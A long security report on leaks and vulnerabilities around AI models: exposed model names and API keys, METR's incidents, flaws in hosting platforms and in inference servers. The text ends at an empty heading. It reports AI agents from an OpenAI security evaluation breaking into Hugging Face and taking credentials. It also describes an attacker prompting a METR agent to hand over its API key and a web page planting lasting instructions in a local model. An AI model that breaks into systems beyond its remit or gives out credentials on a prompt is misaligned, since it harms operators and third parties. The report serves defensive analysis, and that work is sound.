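On 22 April, the day after Bloomberg's report, some OpenAI customers with Pro accounts saw several internal model names in the model menu of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a menu for internal use had apparently gone live by mistake. The menu included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date Looks Set for Today* also lists oai-2.1, "arcanine" and several versions of glacier-alpha.

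The Reddit user who posted screenshots guessed that OpenAI's team had put an internal test environment into the public product. This is plausible, but the user was a customer and was only guessing. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that OpenAI withdrew the list within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already hinting at a Thursday release, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying subscribers on Thursday 23 April, Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*.

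It is less clear whether anyone could use the models on the list. KOCPC mentions "testing" as well as screenshots, but gives no firm evidence that an unreleased model responded. A customer who picks a forbidden model from the menu gets an error message if the server checks each customer's permissions. But if the server relies on the menu to hide internal models, customers can use any that the menu lists by mistake.

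The harm for GPT-5.5 was probably small, since OpenAI lost about a day of secrecy. The other names may matter for longer. An outsider would be unlikely to guess "arcanine" from a naming format, but the name has been known since 22 April.

### A key to 60 private models

Someone with a powerful enough key may not have to guess names either. By early March 2025, a member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had put an API key in a public GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a site that covers computer crime, reported the leak on 1 May. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys had publicised it first, and GitGuardian, which scans public code for keys and passwords, noticed his post.

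GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (trained further, usually on more specialised data). They included an unreleased version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, called grok-2.5V, and a development model called research-grok-2p5v-1018. Others had more specific purposes, judging by names such as "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said some models seemed to have been fine-tuned on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla, two more of Musk's companies.

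Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, so access to these models could have exposed some of that data too. Caturegli saw no sign that the key gave access to government or user data, but he thought the private models might unintentionally reveal details of internal work at xAI, Twitter or SpaceX. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, suggested that an attacker could alter a model for their own purposes or try to plant code in the supply chain. The leaked key let its holder query models, which does not change their weights. An attacker would have needed further permissions to alter a model, and KrebsOnSecurity gives no evidence that the key carried them.

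GitGuardian sent the employee an automatic warning on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI told GitGuardian to submit the report through its bug bounty programme. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub.

Removing the repository stopped new visitors from finding the key, but anyone who had copied it in March could keep using it until xAI revoked it. KrebsOnSecurity reports the removal but does not mention a revocation. Neither xAI nor the employee answered its questions, so it is unknown whether a stranger ever used the key.

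xAI had another leak that summer. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 14 July that Marko Elez had accidentally published an xAI key over the weekend. Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting body associated with Musk, and had access to sensitive databases at several federal agencies. He had left the key in a script called agent.py, which he uploaded to GitHub, and it gave access to 52 models, according to Apostol, in *Marko Elez DOGE API Key Leak Exposes Access to 52 LLMs*. Some of these were probably public, so the number doesn't show how many unreleased models he exposed. But two keys, held by people at two different organisations, each opened dozens of models. This suggests that xAI issued broad keys as a matter of routine.

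### A stolen key that opened only public models

METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before their release. It therefore holds keys and test results that people like the Mythos group would want. In August 2026 METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year, along with the system it uses to classify its information:

| Level | Data | Keys |
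|---|---|---|
| Published | transcripts and results already public | none |
| Generic model access | unpublished results on public models | keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | outputs of private models, and hidden reasoning | keys to private models, to hidden reasoning, or to models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive | model designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | none listed |

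An evaluator's most sensitive keys can therefore do things that no ordinary customer's key can. METR restricts access to the top two levels and lets its researchers work more freely with the lower ones.

The first incident began in March, when a researcher with no access to the upper levels was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, using a web application written largely by AI. The application was supposed to admit only people who signed in through Google, but a flaw silently disabled the sign-in and left the server open to the internet for several days. Engineers say a system "fails open" when the part that checks visitors breaks and everyone gets in. If the application had failed closed, it would have locked everyone out, including the researcher, who would soon have noticed.

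METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. Once inside the server, the attacker prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key and set up a way to get back in later. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to run up about $600,000 of usage. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

Nobody noticed partly because the credits were free. There was no bill to alarm anyone, no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time no way to set a limit on that sort of key. METR's internal dashboard also did not show every user the requests rejected for exceeding the rate limit. METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, since large evaluations of unreleased models produce plenty of both. The Mythos group may have gone unnoticed for a similar reason. A contractor who evaluates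 models is expected to try all sorts of tasks, so building a few simple websites would probably not stand out.

When METR realised that the traffic did not belong to any evaluation, it traced the traffic to the researcher's server, revoked the researcher's access, replaced the keys and told the AI company. METR's outside security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR and Calif found nothing compromised beyond the one key.

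That key gave access only to public models, so the thief used a great deal of someone else's computing power but learned nothing about unreleased models. The researcher had been about as careless as the xAI employee, but the consequences differed because METR had kept its keys to private models separate from the key it gave this researcher, while a single xAI key gave access to both public and private models.

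METR has since tightened its rules on putting its keys or data on equipment it does not control. Researchers now need a security review before they put an application online, and METR has added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

### The attempt on METR in May

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to be after money, and METR thinks they may have wanted access to frontier models, the most capable ones. They relied heavily on AI agents to search for weaknesses. They tried stolen passwords on METR's login services, tried to get access tokens, scanned new services as METR put them online, and sent deceptive messages to staff.

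During the same period, METR inadvertently let visitors to its public website, which hosts transcripts of its tests, send read-only queries to the underlying database. By default the queries returned only public records, but a bug made it possible to reach unpublished ones. Those should all have concerned public models, so the bug alone ought to have exposed nothing very sensitive. But METR had also accidentally put some sensitive model data in the database, which under its classification means outputs from private models or outputs that include hidden reasoning.

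An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR took the query function offline and paid a bounty. The hackers had also probed the function in passing, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug or seen anything private. To see private data, they would have had to exploit the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely.

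That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much METR recorded at the time. METR later extended its logging of database queries, so its records from early May may have had gaps. METR also missed a chance to catch the bug earlier. After the tip-off, it shut down nearly all its public services, including the query function, but it restored the function a few days later without noticing the problem. The hackers did not try the function again.

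Even if they had found the bug, they would have obtained transcripts, not access to a model. METR reports that the bug exposed some sensitive outputs but no keys to private models.

METR now runs its public applications on systems separate from its internal ones, so that a mistake in a public website can't expose internal data. It has also hired a head of security, shut down old systems it no longer needed, made its credentials expire sooner and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys. It regards both incidents as near misses.

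### Leaked secrets at 50 AI companies

METR repaired its website because a stranger found the fault and reached someone who acted on it, but such warnings do not always get through. In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz looked for leaked keys and passwords at the 50 private companies on Forbes's list of leading AI firms. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn companies failed to reach them or received no reply, according to its *Exposure Report*. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports.

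Wiz searched parts of GitHub that ordinary scans tend to miss. It searched project histories, where GitHub keeps the earlier version of a file after a programmer deletes a key from it. Copies of a project, called forks, may also contain the key, and Wiz could find keys even in forks that their owners had deleted. It also searched the personal repositories of people who seemed to work for the companies, judging by clues such as account names and contributions to company code. Wiz looked for types of key that standard scanners often do not recognise, many of which were for newer AI services.

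Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the companies with a presence on GitHub, or about 30 companies. One had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, so the leak presumably came from somebody's personal account. Wiz found no leak at another company with 60 public repositories, which it attributed to good management of secrets.

Wiz sells security products and set out to show that the problem was common, but the main weakness of its 65% figure is that it counts many kinds of leaked secret. Many of the keys opened tools that the companies used and had nothing to do with unreleased models, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of leading AI companies had exposed a model. At LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, leaked keys gave access to the company's monitoring platform and would have let an intruder list its members. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic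 voices, had left one of its own high-level keys in a plain-text settings file. Both companies fixed their leaks promptly.

In a deleted fork, Wiz found one company's Hugging Face token (a kind of key), which gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other keys belonging to the company's employees exposed the training data for many private models.

The Hugging Face token may have been more dangerous than the xAI key, which let its holder send prompts to models running on xAI's machines. A Hugging Face token with permission to read a model's files generally lets its holder download them, and those files usually include the weights.

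Nobody has reported that outsiders took weights in this case or in the Mythos, Codex, xAI and METR cases. Wiz did not have permission to name the company, so others can't ask it whether anyone found the token before Wiz did.

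## Flaws in hosting platforms shared by many customers

An attacker may need only an ordinary account to exploit a hosting platform, whereas using a leaked Hugging Face token requires finding one first. Hugging Face, Replicate and Google's Vertex AI all let customers upload their own models, which run on the platform's machines and answer requests through an API. In 2024, security researchers uploaded malicious models to all three and accessed resources that should have been off-limits to the uploader.

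### Why a model can carry a program

Suppose the insurance company from the first section trains its own model to sort claim letters and uploads it to a hosting platform. The weights are only numbers, but many models are saved in pickle, a Python file format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. These instructions can include running a function chosen by whoever made the file. The function runs while the file is loading, before the platform's software can check what it has received.

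Some platforms accept containers instead. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so a customer who uploads one is openly supplying code.

A shared hosting platform has to assume that any customer might run any program on its machines. Giving every customer separate machines would be safer, but graphics processors are expensive and would often sit idle. Replicate and Hugging Face used Kubernetes, which runs many containers across a group of machines called a cluster, where each machine is a node. Kubernetes places containers in small groups called pods, and the containers in a pod share a network connection. Customers may also share a queue of incoming requests, or a registry where the platform stores everyone's containers.

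Several boundaries separate a malicious customer from the others. The container should keep the customer's program away from the rest of the node, network rules should limit which systems it can contact, and passwords and permissions should limit what it can do on them. The researchers usually found that some of these boundaries worked and one or two did not.

### Replicate's shared queue

In January 2024 Wiz reported a flaw to Replicate, which runs customers' models and lets others use them. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers uploaded their own container and ran commands inside it. Replicate's business is running customers' code, so this access was not itself a flaw. The researchers could not easily get out of the container onto the node, and their pod had no credentials for the cluster's control system.

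The network boundary failed. The researchers' container shared its network with a second one, which Replicate calls the director. The director sends the model its instructions and communicates with the rest of the platform, so it held passwords that customers' models should never have access to. The researchers noticed that the director had an open connection to a database. Replicate did not encrypt its internal traffic, so they could read everything that passed over the connection. The database required a password that they didn't have, but the director had already logged in, so they were able to insert their own commands into its session.

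The database held a queue of requests from many customers. Each entry contained a prompt, the name of a model, some details about the user, and an address for notifications about the answer. The researchers ran their test on a request from a second account of their own. They replaced the notification address with one they controlled, received the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have read the prompts and results of every Replicate customer and queried their private models.

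Replicate published its account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, on 23 May 2024 under the usernames nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. The attack was possible only because the model had low-level access to the director's network and the traffic was also unencrypted. Replicate already knew about the missing encryption, but thought it had time to fix it because it believed its containers were isolated on the network. It had missed that the model and the director shared a network.

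Replicate removed the low-level network privileges from all model containers on 2 February, just over two weeks after the original report and less than 24 hours after Wiz advised it to do so. Since 20 February it has also encrypted all internal traffic from the models' pods. It found no evidence that anyone except Wiz had known about the flaw, or that anyone had exploited it.

Wiz later found another way to reach the queue. In a conference talk, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025), one of its researchers described using a new vulnerability, which affected many cloud companies, to escape from a Replicate container onto the node. A password exposed there gave access to the central database, again putting customers' prompts and answers at risk. The repairs of February 2024 would not have stopped this, because someone with the password can log in directly without listening to the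 director's traffic.

### Hugging Face's model files and cluster secrets

Hugging Face stores and runs customers' models. Wiz published its findings on the platform's security on 4 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*.

Wiz's researchers took a copy of GPT-2, changed its pickle file so that loading the file would run their program, and uploaded it as a private model. When they sent the model a question, Hugging Face loaded the file and the program ran. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked those it considered dangerous, but Wiz noted that customers could still run a marked file on the platform.

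The program was now in a pod on a cluster hosted by Amazon. Machines in Amazon's cloud can request credentials that prove their identity from a local service. This service should have responded only to the node, the machine running the pod, but it also responded to the pod. The researchers could then use the node's credentials to act as the node within the cluster and read secrets stored there. Wiz had seen this weakness often enough elsewhere to include it in a public training exercise, and described it as a common misconfiguration or unsafe default of Amazon's Kubernetes service.

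The researchers found a second problem in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts small applications. Running applications were well isolated, but the process that built them could reach an internal registry that also held other customers' applications. They could have downloaded any application stored there or overwritten it with a malicious version.

It is somewhat unclear how much of other customers' data Wiz could reach. According to an entry in Wiz's incident database, the researchers gained access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. The detailed report supports this well for Spaces, since the registry was open to reading and writing. For private models, it describes secrets that let the researchers move around the cluster and would often lead to other customers' data. It includes no test on a second account like the one at Replicate.

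Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the attack. It did not report whether it had looked for earlier misuse, unlike Replicate, which found that nobody had exploited its flaw. Hugging Face had considered banning pickle but decided against it for the time being because so many developers still used the format. It relied instead on warnings, automatic scanning, stronger separation of the areas where models run, and a safer format called Safetensors.

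In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face. They used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing machine, and from there obtained credentials for several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Elastic adds that the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to security-test challenges, in five datasets. Hugging Face fixed the two flaws that had let a dataset run code, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced the exposed credentials and set stricter rules for what its clusters will run.

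The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only the logs and machines investigators examined.

### Answers delivered to the wrong customer

Customers' data can also get mixed up without a malicious upload. On 23 September 2025 Google discovered that Vertex AI was sending some customers answers meant for others. The cause was a fault in some of its internal proxies, which pass requests on to the models.

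A program with a long request can first send only the opening lines, including the header "Expect: 100-continue", to check that the server is ready for the rest. The server then replies twice to the same request, first with a short go-ahead and then with the answer. According to Google Cloud, some proxies mishandled this header, and the answer to one request could be delivered as the answer to a later one.

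Google has not described every step, but faults of this type often work roughly like this. Suppose requests from the insurer, a hospital and a bank travel one after another over the same connection between a proxy and a model. The proxy treats the go-ahead as the insurer's complete answer. When the summary of the insurer's claim letter arrives next, the proxy sends it to the hospital. The bank then gets the hospital's answer, and every later customer on that connection gets the answer meant for the customer before them.

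The fault affected only streamed answers, and only models from outside Google. Gemini was not affected. Google repaired the groups of models at different times:

| Models on Vertex AI | Repaired (US Pacific time) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | 26 September, 12:45 am |
| Open models run by Google, from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama | 28 September, 2:43 am |
| Mistral and AI21 | 28 September, 11:00 am |
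| Models that customers deployed themselves, if reached through public endpoints | 28 September, 7:10 pm |

An endpoint is the address where a deployed model receives requests. Customers with private or dedicated endpoints were not affected. Dedicated endpoints are the default for models deployed from Google's Model Garden.

The public catalogue's entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-11915* (2025), gives 26 September as the repair date for all partner models. The bulletin gives the same date for Claude, but 28 September for Mistral and AI21, which are also partner models. The later date is the better one to use when checking old Mistral traffic.

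The entry gives the flaw a severity of 6.9 out of 10, and an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no known exploitation. But this flaw could expose an answer without anybody trying to exploit it, so that assessment is less reassuring than it would be for most flaws. Google Cloud described the number of misdirected answers only as "limited" and did not say when the problem began. It published the bulletin on 21 October, just over three weeks after the last repair. The insurer could not tell from the bulletin whether a hospital had received one of its summaries.

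An earlier Vertex flaw, CVE-2024-12236, which Google announced on 6 December 2024, let data leave the perimeters that customers had set up with VPC Service Controls. This Google feature is meant to stop even someone working inside a company's cloud systems from sending data out. But a request to Gemini could include the web address of an image or other media file for the model to process. Someone inside the perimeter could encode confidential data in that address, and the data would leave with the request for the file. The flaw did not give one customer access to another's data, but it mattered to companies that feared a dishonest employee or an intruder already in their systems.

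Google Cloud fixed it by returning an error whenever a request contains such an address and the perimeter is on. Customers did not have to do anything, but those with a perimeter can no longer have Gemini fetch media this way.

### Copying fine-tuned models out of Vertex AI

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own data, and they may value the result more than anything else they keep on the platform. In November 2024, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that one malicious model on Vertex AI could copy all the others in the same customer's project (The Hacker News, 2024).

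Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes an attacker who puts a poisoned model in a public repository. An engineer at the insurer downloads it and deploys it on Vertex AI, where Google runs it in an area set aside for the insurer. The model's code then acts under a service account, an identity that Google gives to software instead of a person. In Unit 42's test, this account could not create or delete anything, but it could view the other models deployed for the same project, including other teams' models, and read access is enough to copy a model.

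Google did not let customers export their fine-tuned language models. Fine-tuning on Vertex AI adds a layer of extra weights, called an adapter, to one of the platform's large models. Unit 42 found the adapters in storage that the service account could read, and copied them. An adapter works only with the model it was made for, and Unit 42 did not report copying any of those models. A thief might therefore be unable to run a stolen adapter, but it may still reveal something about the customer's training data.

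The same research found that anyone allowed to start a custom training job could use the job's service account to read all the storage and databases in the project. Both flaws gave access only within a single customer's project, so they are mainly a danger to large organisations, where many people can start a job or deploy a model but few should see everything. Google told Unit 42 that it had fixed both, though *ModeLeak* gives no details of the fixes.

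Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes an attack from outside the customer's project. It exploited the library that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If the customer didn't specify a storage area, the library generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. These names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create a storage area with that name first. The library checked that the storage area existed but not who owned it, so it sent the model to the attacker.

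The attacker could then replace the model with a poisoned one. In the test, the attacker had about two and a half seconds to do this before Google's systems collected the file, and a program made the swap in 1.4 seconds. When the customer deployed the model, it ran the attacker's code and sent out the credentials of its service account. The attack worked only if the customer had never used the default storage area in that region, but it did not require the customer to make a mistake or install anything suspicious.

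Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google's first repair, on 31 March in version 1.144.0 of the library, added a random string to the storage area's name so that nobody could guess it. The second, on 15 April in version 1.148.0, made the library check that the storage area belonged to the customer's own project. The check is the more fundamental repair because it still works if an attacker learns the name. Customers need version 1.148.0 or later to have both repairs.

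In the 2026 report, the stolen credentials belonged to a service account with the same name as the one in *ModeLeak*, custom-online-prediction, and they could again read models from the customer's other deployments. Unit 42 used them to retrieve a complete model with its trained weights in its own test environment. Google's repairs may have closed the route used in 2024, but the account still had access to much more than the one model it was running.

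Unit 42 also examined Agent Engine, a part of Vertex AI for running AI agents. Its report *Double Agents*, which Security Point Break (2026) covered on 1 April, found that an agent's default service account could read all the files in the customer's cloud storage. The account could also download restricted Google software, including some of the code behind Agent Engine. Altering that software would have put other customers at risk, but Google told the researchers that the account could not do so.

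Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can do, and recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own that has fewer permissions. Companies that do this are much better protected, but an agent keeps the broad default permissions until the customer changes its account.

### Which repairs prevent a repeat

Safetensors prevents the attack that Wiz used on Hugging Face's model files, because the format stores only arrays of numbers and has no instruction for running a function. The security company Trail of Bits audited the library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports a favourable result. But the attacker chooses which format to upload, so a platform that accepts both Safetensors and pickle is still exposed to attacks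 through pickle files. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a way to compromise Safetensors using a malicious model in the older PyTorch format.

Platforms that can't stop using pickle have weaker options. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) presents a tool that loads a pickle file only if the code it calls is on an approved list. This should block attacks nobody has seen before, provided that nothing on the list is dangerous. Ordinary scanners look for known signs of malicious code and can miss new ones. Hugging Face extended its scanning in October 2025 through a partnership with VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware. Scanning helps developers decide what to download, but even perfect scanning would not have stopped Wiz in 2024, because the platform ran flagged files anyway.

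A safer file format also does not protect a platform that accepts containers, such as Replicate, or one that runs code from a dataset, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. These platforms have to limit what the code they run can access.

Network rules can partly contain an intruder. Google Cloud advises companies without such rules to assume that an intruder in one pod can reach any network resource that any other pod can, including another pod's database. Rules that allow only a few necessary connections can block routes that nobody has thought of. Replicate made a narrower change when it removed network privileges, which stopped one method of getting at the director's connection. Wiz recommended that Hugging Face use a setting that keeps pods from obtaining the node's credentials, which also closes one path. Attackers use that path often, so closing it is worthwhile, but the credentials remain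 as powerful as before if someone gets onto the node another way.

Giving each customer a separate node provides stronger isolation. In an older study of a non-AI container platform, Unit 42 escaped from a container and found no other customer's container on the machine. The platform's designers had planned for such escapes. Yet the researchers could still use the node's credentials to list the other pods and nodes in the cluster. Separate nodes would probably not have protected Replicate's queue in the 2025 attack either, because the attacker needed only the password on the node and nothing from another customer's container.

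A separate queue for each customer, or a password that opens only one customer's part of a shared queue, could have blocked both attacks on Replicate. An attacker could still have taken over the director's connection or found the password, but would have seen only their own requests. Similarly, if each model deployed on Vertex AI had a service account that could read only that model, a poisoned model could not copy the rest, whether it came from a public collection or a swapped upload. Of these repairs, narrower permissions offer the broadest protection because they work regardless of how the attacker got in.

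They are also tedious to maintain, since every new feature may need a permission nobody foresaw. An account that lacks a permission it needs fails visibly, but extra permissions cause no trouble until someone abuses them.

Permissions cannot prevent misdirected answers, because every customer in that case was allowed to send the request. Google corrected how its proxies handle one header and added tests and alerts to catch the same fault if it returns. Another mismatch between a proxy and a model's server could produce the same result. Keeping different customers' requests on separate connections would give more general protection, because a misdirected answer would still go to the customer who sent the earlier request.

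## Flaws in the software that serves open models

Replicate, Hugging Face and Google employ people to keep each customer's models and data separate. A company can avoid these platforms by downloading an open model, whose weights anyone may copy, and running it on its own machines. This keeps its prompts in-house, but the company then has to do the provider's security work itself, usually with free third-party software.

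Ollama, vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton are widely used inference servers. Ollama downloads and runs language models on an ordinary computer. Its package on the software site Docker Hub has been downloaded more than 100 million times, according to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). vLLM serves language models to many users at once. Triton runs models built with many AI frameworks, according to Security Affairs' *Chaining NVIDIA’s Triton Server flaws exposes AI systems to remote takeover*.

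### Why so many servers answer anyone

The insurance company from the first section might start with one employee running Ollama on a laptop. By default, Ollama accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so no other machine can reach it. The local API has no login, which is hardly a problem on a private laptop.

A user who wants to share a model with colleagues can open the Ollama server to the network with a setting described in Ollama's documentation, but changing the setting does not add a login. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that if the machine is also reachable from the internet, anyone can list, use and copy its models or add new ones. The documentation also shows how to put Ollama behind a proxy, but its sample configuration forwards outside requests without requiring a password.

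vLLM has no login either when freshly installed. Operators can set an API key, though in some versions the key did not protect every route into the server.

A local server can still be exposed, because a browser on the same computer can reach it. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows setup of NVIDIA's NemoClaw software that left an Ollama API open without a login. A malicious web page could have used DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat a local server as part of the website, to plant lasting instructions in the model.

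### A model file that misstates its size

Anyone who can reach an open server can use its model. In Ollama versions before 0.17.1, a flaw (CVE-2026-7482) also let them read parts of the server's memory.

Ollama loads models from GGUF files. A GGUF file begins with a header that describes the blocks of weights after it, including where each block starts and how large it is. Ollama did not check these figures against the length of the file. If the header listed a block as larger than the data in the file, the server read past the end of that data into adjacent memory.

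Suppose two tiny model files are each 100 bytes long, where a byte holds about one letter of text:

| File | Weights start at byte | Declared size | Declared end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered | 20 | 800 | 820 | 100 |

With the altered file, the server reads 80 bytes of weights and then 720 bytes unrelated to the model. If those 720 bytes hold part of a claim letter, the server reads about 120 words of it. Checking the claimed end of the weights, byte 820, against the file's length of 100 bytes before reading would have prevented this.

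The flaw was in the code for quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to make the model smaller and faster. Ollama is written in Go, a language that normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of a block of memory. Cyera, the security company that reported the flaw, found that Ollama's developers had bypassed this protection only in the quantization code.

The server wrote the stray memory into a new model file, which an outsider could then send to another server using Ollama's function for publishing models. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), neither creating a model nor publishing one required a login.

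The memory could contain other users' conversations, API keys and system prompts (the instructions an operator puts before every user's question). It could also contain environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, where operators often keep passwords. In Cyera's test, an attacker exploited the flaw while three users talked to a model, and obtained user prompts, system prompts and environment variables.

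Cyera describes this as a leak of the server's entire memory. An attacker can choose how much to read but probably has little control over what is stored there, so a busy server shared by a whole company would leak more than an idle one. The flaw scores 9.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.8 on a newer version.

### The repair in version 0.17.1

Ollama released version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). This version checks that each block's declared start and size fit within the file, and checks the length again before quantization.

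Many operators had no reason to hurry to update, because Ollama did not present the release as a security update and the flaw had no CVE number until late April. Echo, the company that eventually assigned the number, said security scanners could not flag the affected servers without one, according to @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026).

On 22 April the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers handle flaws, published a second report, *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026). It describes what looks like the same fault, which Jeremy Brown had found with the help of AI. CERT/CC had been unable to reach Ollama and stated that no patch was available, although version 0.17.1 had come out eight weeks earlier. The report recommends the kind of check that 0.17.1 had added, so that version may well fix the faults in both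 reports. But the separate catalogue entry for Brown's report, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757*, lists only version 0.13.5 as affected and does not name a repaired version.

Ollama downloads updates automatically on Mac and Windows, and the user restarts it to apply them. On Linux, the user has to run the installer again. In May, NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates because the updater had unpatched flaws.

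The February checks did not cover every size declared in a model file. NVD's *CVE-2026-65315* describes a later flaw in which Ollama reserved as much memory as a file's header declared, without checking whether the file was long enough to need it. A file of less than a kilobyte could crash the server. The flaw does not reveal anyone's data, but it results from the same failure to check declared sizes.

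### A video decoder inside vLLM's API

Some models accept pictures and videos as well as text. A customer of a vLLM server can send such a model the web address of a video. vLLM fetches the video and passes it to OpenCV, an image-processing library, which decodes it with a bundled copy of the FFmpeg library. GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026) reproduces the vLLM project's advisory of 2 February, which describes how an outsider could use this feature to run commands on the server by combining two faults.

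One flaw was in how vLLM handled invalid images. It returned an error message that included an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who corrupts some memory doesn't know which address to target. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the message reduced the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about eight.

The other fault was in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also be used inside videos. A malformed file made the decoder write past the end of the memory reserved for it. This let an outsider change neighbouring memory, including values that determine what the program does next, whereas Ollama's flaw let them read it. An attacker who knew roughly where things were in memory could make the server run their commands.

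The flaw affects vLLM servers that run a video model, from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical because the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. According to vLLM's advisory, the attack could still work through one of the server's other routes even if an API key was set.

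The insurer's engineers may not know that their server contains FFmpeg, because they chose vLLM, not its components. But once the API accepts videos from strangers, FFmpeg has to process them, so a flaw in its decoder makes the API vulnerable. A review of vLLM's own code could find the error message that leaks information, but not the flaw in the decoder. Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* lists the vulnerable FFmpeg as part of OpenCV's package, so updating a separate copy of FFmpeg on the same machine would probably not have helped. An operator who needs only text can avoid this risk by not serving a video model.

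### Unsafe code copied between projects

Code that programmers copy from one project into another is harder for a scanner to check than a library, because it often has no name or version number to look up.

Serving a large model can involve several processes or machines that exchange messages. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported a flaw in several projects that received these messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpacked them with pickle, the format that Wiz had exploited at Hugging Face. Anyone who could send a message to one of these connections might therefore be able to run a program on the server.

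Oligo Security traced the problem to a flaw in Meta's software for its Llama models, CVE-2024-50050, The Hacker News (2025) reports. The same pattern appeared in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular Max, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ*. Oligo, which named the pattern ShadowMQ, found that programmers had copied whole files between projects, sometimes line for line.

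Because the other projects had copied Meta's code instead of using it as a shared library, Meta's fix did not repair their versions, and each project had to find and fix its own. The danger of each copy depended partly on the installation, because an attacker had to be able to reach a connection meant for the server's own processes. The two severity scores reported for Meta's original flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, are far enough apart that one team might schedule the repair for next month and another might do it the same day.

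### Small leaks in NVIDIA's Triton

Severity scores can also mislead because they usually rate each flaw by itself. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described three flaws in the part of Triton that runs models through Python. NVIDIA rated two of them high and the third medium, SecurityWeek reports. The attack began with a minor leak of internal information, as in vLLM. An outsider without a login could combine the three flaws to take complete control of the server. The attacker could then steal the models on it or intercept the data it was processing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*.

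Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two more flaws in Triton, found at about the same time. Each has a severity of 9.8 and affects versions up to 25.06. Automated tools had flagged the suspicious code, but it took manual work to show that an outsider could exploit it. Trail of Bits showed that an attacker could crash the server and thought that running code on it was a realistic possibility.

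Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write* (2025) describes a flaw from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks. Combined with other flaws, it let an attacker run code with the machine's highest privileges without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) lists Triton version 25.07 as the fix for the main flaw in Wiz's chain, and NVIDIA addressed the Pwn2Own flaw in the same security bulletin.

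### How many servers are open

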